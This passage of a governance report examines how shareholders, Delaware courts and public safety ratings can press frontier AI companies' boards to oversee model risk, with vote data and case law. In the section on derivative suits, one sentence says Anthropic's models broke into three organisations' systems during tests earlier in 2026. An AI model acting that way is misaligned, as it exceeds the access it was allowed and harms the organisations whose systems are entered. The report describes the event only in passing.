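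Congress could make the promise enforceable. According to Crowell & Moring, it is considering the FRONTIER Act, whose principles include strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. In 2025, a committee that advises the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended that companies be required to report to investors how their boards oversee the use of AI. This would add another duty to describe governance without changing who makes the decisions, and it would apply to far more companies than SB 53 does, including many that only use AI.

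The administration has since set deadlines. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December, members of his AI task force met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of the meeting. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They must have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

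The language about directors is weaker. Each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord. A committee could do this by checking that an internal team exists and that someone has signed the auditor's contract, without discussing whether any model is safe.

The order of the dates also weakens the committee, because management can hire the auditor in December and the directors who are supposed to oversee that auditor may not meet until a month later. A company's audit committee normally chooses the firm that checks the accounts. Here management may already have chosen the auditor and agreed what it can examine, unless the directors ask to approve the contract before anyone signs it.

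## What shareholders, courts and public raters can do

Shareholders can sue directors who ignore a serious danger, but usually only after it has cost the company a lot of money. At annual meetings, they can also propose stronger board oversight of AI, but every such proposal put to a vote at Amazon and Alphabet from 2024 to 2026 failed. Outside groups grade the companies' governance, but no company is known to have given its directors more power over releases because of a grade.

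All of these levers are slow. If a developer plans to launch a dangerous model next week, a shareholder who found out today could do very little about it.

| Lever | Who can use it | What they need to know | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder proposal | An investor who has held $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one | Public information | One vote a year, months after filing |
| Vote against a director | Anyone with voting shares | Public information | Once a year at most |
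| Inspection of records | Any shareholder with a proper purpose | Some evidence of wrongdoing | Weeks, or months if the company resists |
| Suit over the duty of oversight | A shareholder who owned shares when the directors failed and still does | Detailed facts about what the directors knew | Years |
| Suit over a PBC's balancing duty | Holders of 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less | How the directors reached their decision | Months or years |
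| Public rating | Anyone | Published documents and companies' answers | Every six months for the best-known index |

### Votes on AI oversight

A shareholder proposal is normally a request, which the board may lawfully refuse even if it wins a majority. Few boards would want to refuse a proposal with majority support, since the same shareholders also vote on the directors, but no board has yet had to decide whether to do so.

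Investors filed their first proposals on board oversight of AI at Amazon and Alphabet in 2024. They asked Amazon to create a board committee on AI and Alphabet to mention AI in a committee's charter. Each proposal won less than a tenth of the vote. In 2025 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, made a milder request at Amazon. It asked for an independent assessment of how well the board and its committees oversaw AI's risks to human rights, according to PRI's *Assessment of board structure for oversight of AI at AMAZON.COM, INC*, an entry in an investor network's database. GeekWire reported that the board opposed the proposal and that it failed. The other seven shareholder proposals on the ballot also failed, as had all 14 in 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon investors again reject all shareholder proposals* (2025).

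| Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | New board committee on AI | Under 10% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | AI oversight in a committee charter | Under 10% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Independent assessment of board oversight of AI | Less than a majority |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.79% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 13.36% |
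| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight in the Audit Committee charter | 3.73% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.21% |

Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy filing summary* (2026) lists no proposal on board oversight of AI on Amazon's 2026 ballot. Amazon had left some shareholder proposals off the ballot that year, and a group of investors blamed the board's nominating committee. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* records their campaign against the committee's longest-serving member. Shareholders can vote only on proposals that reach the ballot, and the company has considerable say over which ones do.

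Microsoft's shareholders did not vote on board oversight of AI in 2025 either. The closest of their six proposals concerned the data the company uses to train AI. Microsoft (2025) reported much more support for two proposals on human rights, which won 27.48% and 26.34%. Microsoft's investors will therefore sometimes oppose management in large numbers, but they have not yet done so over AI. Their next meeting is on 8 December, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026).

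None of these proposals asked for a director's vote on releases or mentioned a frontier safety framework. The 2026 Alphabet proposal, as quoted in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, was about AI risks to the human rights of users and others. Investors worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons have had no proposal on those risks to vote for.

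### What the founders' votes do at Alphabet

Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, the two together hold 52.7% of all votes.

A proposal that both of Alphabet's founders oppose fails even if every other shareholder at the meeting supports it. The founders hold about 7.47 billion of the 14.18 billion votes that Alphabet's shares carry. In June 2026 shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on the proposals, counting abstentions, and a proposal needed more than half of them, or about 6.19 billion, to pass. If the founders voted all their shares, all other shareholders together cast about 4.9 billion.

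The proposal on AI oversight would have failed even without the founders' votes, because ordinary investors also cast most of their votes against it. It received 461 million votes. Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, so the analysis assumed that all 8.36 billion Class B votes went against the proposal and excluded them. That leaves 4.01 billion votes, of which 461 million is 11.5%.

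A proposal to give every share one vote officially won 31.1%, but the same calculation puts its support at an estimated 96% without Class B shares. Alphabet's outside investors almost all want the founders to have less control, but few of them want AI written into a committee's charter. They may have accepted the board's argument that the full board already oversees AI, or may dislike telling directors how to divide their work.

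Shareholders can also vote against the directors responsible for AI, which is a stronger protest than an advisory proposal, but few have. Penny Pritzker, who chaired the Microsoft committee that oversees responsible AI, won 99.47% of the vote in 2025. Roger Ferguson, who chairs Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, won 98.5% in 2026, or 95.4% excluding Class B shares. At Anthropic, outside investors could not remove a director by voting, even if they all agreed, because of the founders' special share and the trust's seats.

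Alphabet's investors may have to wait before they can bring the proposal again. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule as it stood in 2025, a company could exclude a repeat proposal for up to three years if the earlier one had won less than 5% of the vote.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with one success, because Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and then cited the committee as a reason to vote against it. The committee more likely came from a lawsuit in which shareholders, led by two Michigan pension funds, accused Alphabet's leaders of exposing the company to antitrust penalties. When Alphabet agreed to settle earlier in 2025, it promised to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Shareholders did change the structure of Alphabet's board, but probably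 through the antitrust suit rather than the proposal.

### The duty of oversight

The Michigan funds brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Shareholders also use derivative suits to enforce directors' duty of oversight. Delaware's Court of Chancery described this duty in *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must try in good faith to make sure they learn of serious problems. It also said such claims were possibly the hardest in company law to win.

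Directors can breach the duty by making no real attempt to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, or by consciously ignoring the reports such a system produces. In both cases a plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and most companies' certificates of incorporation protect directors from paying damages for it.

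For more than twenty years, judges dismissed most of these claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, made it easier to plead that a board had failed to set up an oversight system. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board's minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no rule about when managers must report a problem.

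The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which sells only ice cream, and that the board had to make some effort to monitor it. Blue Bell's lawyers pointed out that the company had safety manuals and government inspections, but the court replied that these governed managers and did not give directors any information.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk, and managers chose when to tell directors about safety. The judge found these allegations enough to let the first kind of claim go ahead. She also allowed a claim that the directors had ignored a warning by treating the first crash largely as a public relations problem and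 leaving the aircraft flying until the second. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in safety.

Both courts decided only that the shareholders' allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. The parties settled before any trial, so neither court found a director liable. Most boards would still fear a lawsuit that got that far.

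Some AI companies' documents describe boards similar to Boeing's as its shareholders described it. Under Amazon's framework, a report on a dangerous model goes to three executives and no directors. Alphabet has a general risk committee whose charter does not mention AI. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Their boards may have private rules that require such reports, and Alphabet's directors say that they regularly discuss AI strategy. But Boeing's directors also regularly discussed aircraft, and the shareholders complained that they discussed production and sales when they should have been discussing safety as well.

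### Applying the duty to frontier AI

A plaintiff would have several problems that the Blue Bell and Boeing shareholders did not.

An oversight claim usually involves lawbreaking. Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for taking a legal business risk that goes badly, and in 2009 they dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages. Until recently, releasing a model with weak safeguards broke no particular law, but California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. Directors who knowingly let management skip a promised safety test would be letting the company break the law, so the wording of a framework can affect whether they face an oversight claim in Delaware.

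A derivative suit also requires that the failure hurt the company. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, and the developer loses no customers or lawsuits as a result, shareholders have almost nothing to recover on its behalf. The people hurt in the attack can't sue for a breach of the duty of oversight unless they own shares. They would have to sue the company for their own injuries.

The "mission critical" argument works best against companies that do little besides AI. It would be strong against Anthropic, where a dangerous model could threaten the whole business. Amazon could answer that it also has retail and cloud businesses, but that defense gets weaker each year as it adds AI to both.

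Shareholders can also normally bring a derivative suit only over events that happened while they owned shares. Anyone who first bought Anthropic stock when it listed in November 2026 cannot sue over its models breaking into three organisations' systems during tests earlier that year. Employees and early investors who held shares then could sue, but the directors probably knew no more about the break-ins at the time than management did.

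OpenAI is a harder case still, because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, which has no shareholders. Investors in the for-profit company could therefore sue only that company's own directors.

Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so Delaware's rules do not bind it. Washington's Supreme Court has followed Delaware on when a shareholder may sue without first asking the board to act, and its judges often find Delaware cases persuasive. A Washington court could still be stricter or more lenient than Delaware's about oversight, and lawyers would have far fewer local rulings to rely on.

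As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued a board over its oversight of frontier AI risk. Musk's suit against OpenAI concerned the promises made when he funded the non-profit, and the state itself brought the California case. The lack of such suits is unsurprising, because no AI accident has yet cost a listed developer nearly as much as the crashes cost Boeing.

### Does a safety committee protect directors or expose them?

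Lawyers who advise boards can argue for or against a safety committee. A plaintiff may later use the committee's reports and minutes to prove that directors knew of a danger, but having a committee also makes it very hard to argue that the board had no system of oversight. Delaware's courts have seen cases of both.

Board records can be used against directors, as happened at Clovis Oncology, a small drug company. Its directors received regular reports on the trial of its most important drug. The reports suggested that managers were counting results that the trial's own rules did not allow, which made the drug look better than it was. The board did nothing, and the share price collapsed when the truth came out. In 2019 the Court of Chancery let a claim against the directors proceed. The company had a good reporting system, but its reports were evidence that the directors had been told about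 the problem.

SolarWinds, a software company, shows how having a board committee can help directors defend a shareholder lawsuit. Hackers hid malicious code in its software in 2020 and used it to get into customers' systems. Two board committees were responsible for cyber risk, but one had received only a single briefing on it, and the full board apparently did not discuss it for about two years. The judge thought the oversight had been poor, but dismissed the lawsuit in 2022 because the committees existed and had not consciously ignored a warning, and because no law required the protections SolarWinds lacked.

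These rulings could matter for an AI developer whose model helps criminals shut down several banks, costing the company billions of dollars in lawsuits and lost customers.

If the board has no safety committee and its minutes contain no mention of dangerous capabilities, the shareholders have a case like the one against Blue Bell. If it has a committee that met every quarter and heard general summaries but never discussed this model, the shareholders would probably lose, as they did at SolarWinds. The directors are most exposed if the committee read a report that the safeguards had failed in a third of tests and the minutes record no questions, because the circulation list shows that they received the report. But if the minutes show that they questioned the staff for two hours, delayed the launch by two weeks and then accepted a new safeguard, a suit would be nearly hopeless, even if the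 safeguard turned out to be useless.

So a committee usually protects directors from liability more than it exposes them to it, and lawyers have little reason to advise a board against having one. But the law also protects a lazy committee quite well, because directors who hear only cheerful summaries have a system in place and no warnings to ignore.

The information a committee receives therefore matters more than whether the committee exists. SB 53 helps by requiring companies to send directors quarterly employee reports, because a director who has received one can't claim she was never warned. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas of work, so a head of safety who deliberately hid a failed test from the board could be personally liable.

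### Inspecting the board's records

A plaintiff in an oversight case needs detailed facts before the case starts, since a judge will dismiss a case based on general suspicions. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect certain company records. The Blue Bell plaintiff used board minutes in which food safety hardly appeared. The Boeing plaintiffs obtained a huge number of documents, including emails between directors and the chief executive, and quoted them at length.

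An investor must have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and some credible evidence of that wrongdoing, though she does not have to prove it. An incident report, a leaked memo or a critical outside review might be enough. The company has five business days to answer her demand. If it refuses, she can go to court, which usually takes months.

Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. The law now lists the records a shareholder can normally get, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received "in connection with" actions they took, and questionnaires in which directors disclose their outside ties. The shareholder must describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable precision, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. She mostly can't get emails or internal messages. A court can order the company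 to provide more records if it kept no proper minutes, or if the shareholder shows a compelling need and has very strong evidence that the records are necessary.

Supporters of the change argued, fairly, that companies were spending too much on answering investors who requested thousands of emails in search of grounds to sue. But the Boeing case would be harder to build today, because minutes are usually short and lawyers have often read them first.

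The new wording also makes a board's decision rights more important to outsiders. If a committee approves a release, the test results it read are materials connected with an action. If it only receives a report "for information", the company can argue that the directors took no action and that the report stays private. Anthropic's board must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing, but only receives ordinary ones. A shareholder would have a better chance of seeing the full version of a report the board had to approve, and anything else the directors read with it. This gives a company that wants to keep its safety evidence from plaintiffs a small extra reason to inform its directors instead of seeking their approval.

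Even if a shareholder's request succeeds, the company can require her to keep the records confidential. The public then learns what they contain only if she sues and the court unseals the complaint.

### Suing a public benefit corporation

Investors in a Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue if the directors neglect their duty to balance profit against the public interest. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

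Listing has made this much easier at Anthropic. Investors previously needed 2% of the company, worth about $22 billion at the offer price, which only a few could have put together. Now they need $2 million in stock, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. A hundred people with $20,000 each could do it, as could a small foundation that cares about AI safety. OpenAI has not yet listed, so its investors still need 2%.

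Getting into court is easier than winning. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that read the safety evidence and released the model anyway will nearly always meet this standard. A plaintiff could have a better chance against a board that never looked at the evidence, because its decision was not informed. At Anthropic, though, managers normally make release decisions without the board, so the directors could reply that they made no decision that required balancing. The plaintiff would then have to argue that the directors failed by leaving these decisions entirely to managers, which is very similar to a claim under the duty of oversight.

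The founders' large holdings of Anthropic stock are of limited help to a shareholder challenging the directors' decisions. Under Delaware law, owning stock does not by itself give a director of a public benefit corporation a conflict of interest when balancing shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects.

The directors would not normally have to pay damages either. Unless the company's certificate provides otherwise, a disinterested director's failure to balance interests properly does not count as bad faith for this purpose, so the usual protection from damages applies. The realistic remedy is a court order, for instance to reconsider a release. A judge might act quickly on an urgent request but would be very reluctant to overrule engineers on whether a model was safe.

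Investors who want *less* caution can also bring this suit. When Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models on 30 November, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could have complained that the directors were neglecting her financial interests. She would probably lose too, because the same generous standard protects a board that has thought about its decision, whichever way it decided.

Members of the public cannot sue under section 367, even though directors must consider their interests. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty. As with the duty of oversight, no one appears to have sued under section 367 over frontier AI risk.

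### What public ratings measure

Public raters can grade companies without owning shares or having evidence of wrongdoing. The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the edition published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

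Readers can learn little about boards from these grades. Three of the four indicators in that area concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns the company's structure. The institute also gave the experts little evidence on structure, though some may have known more from their own work. The entry for OpenAI mentioned that the Safety and Security Committee would continue in its current role, but not that the committee can halt a release. The entry for Anthropic was a year old and described the trust's majority on the board as still to come. The entry for Google DeepMind read only "For-profit company (part of Google)", with nothing about Alphabet's directors or their committees.

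The experts' remarks on safety frameworks are more useful. They noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's does not define who decides. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. That would be a big change, but it would give the final say to staff whom the chief executive appoints for a year at a time. A veto for the board's own committee would be harder for him to bypass.

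The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings and updated them in July 2026. SaferAI looks more directly at the board than the institute does, and gives credit for a board committee that oversees decisions about risk. The institute's experts did their own scoring, but they also received SaferAI's evidence. The two ratings are therefore not fully independent, and their agreement about a company is weaker confirmation than it seems.

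The idea of checking for a board risk committee predates both sets of 2026 ratings. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. The list included a permanent board committee to oversee risk management, and the experts broadly supported the practices on it. OpenAI's board had no such committee at the time, so the existence of one would have been significant. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet all have a committee that could qualify, so checking only whether one exists no longer distinguishes them.

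### Whether companies respond

Some companies take the index seriously enough to answer the institute's survey. Five did so for the December 2025 edition, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). Five of nine did so in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) lists xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as the companies that did not answer. All four received low grades, so a company that expects a bad result may see little point in answering.

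Whistleblowing policy is the clearest case where a company may have improved in response to a public rating. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its policy, according to *AI安全指数*, a Chinese repost of that summer's edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. By the 2026 edition, Anthropic had published one too. Anthropic may have done so because it was embarrassed by the index. But California had meanwhile passed SB 53, which includes rules on whistleblowers, and a company that has to write such a policy anyway gives up little by publishing it.

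There has been no comparable change on boards. By mid-November OpenAI had not published a new framework that removed its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and neither Google DeepMind nor Meta is known to have given directors a vote on releases. Four months is a short time to rewrite a framework, and companies rarely explain why they change one. Several companies also moved in the opposite direction while the index was grading them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic did so while holding the highest overall grade.

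Asking companies a better question might elicit more information than giving them a lower grade. The institute's survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing. It could add one asking which directors saw the test results for the company's last major model, and how many days before release they saw them. Companies could answer without revealing anything dangerous. Investors could then compare the answer with the charter, and a company that had told its directors a week after the launch would have to say so or leave the question unanswered.
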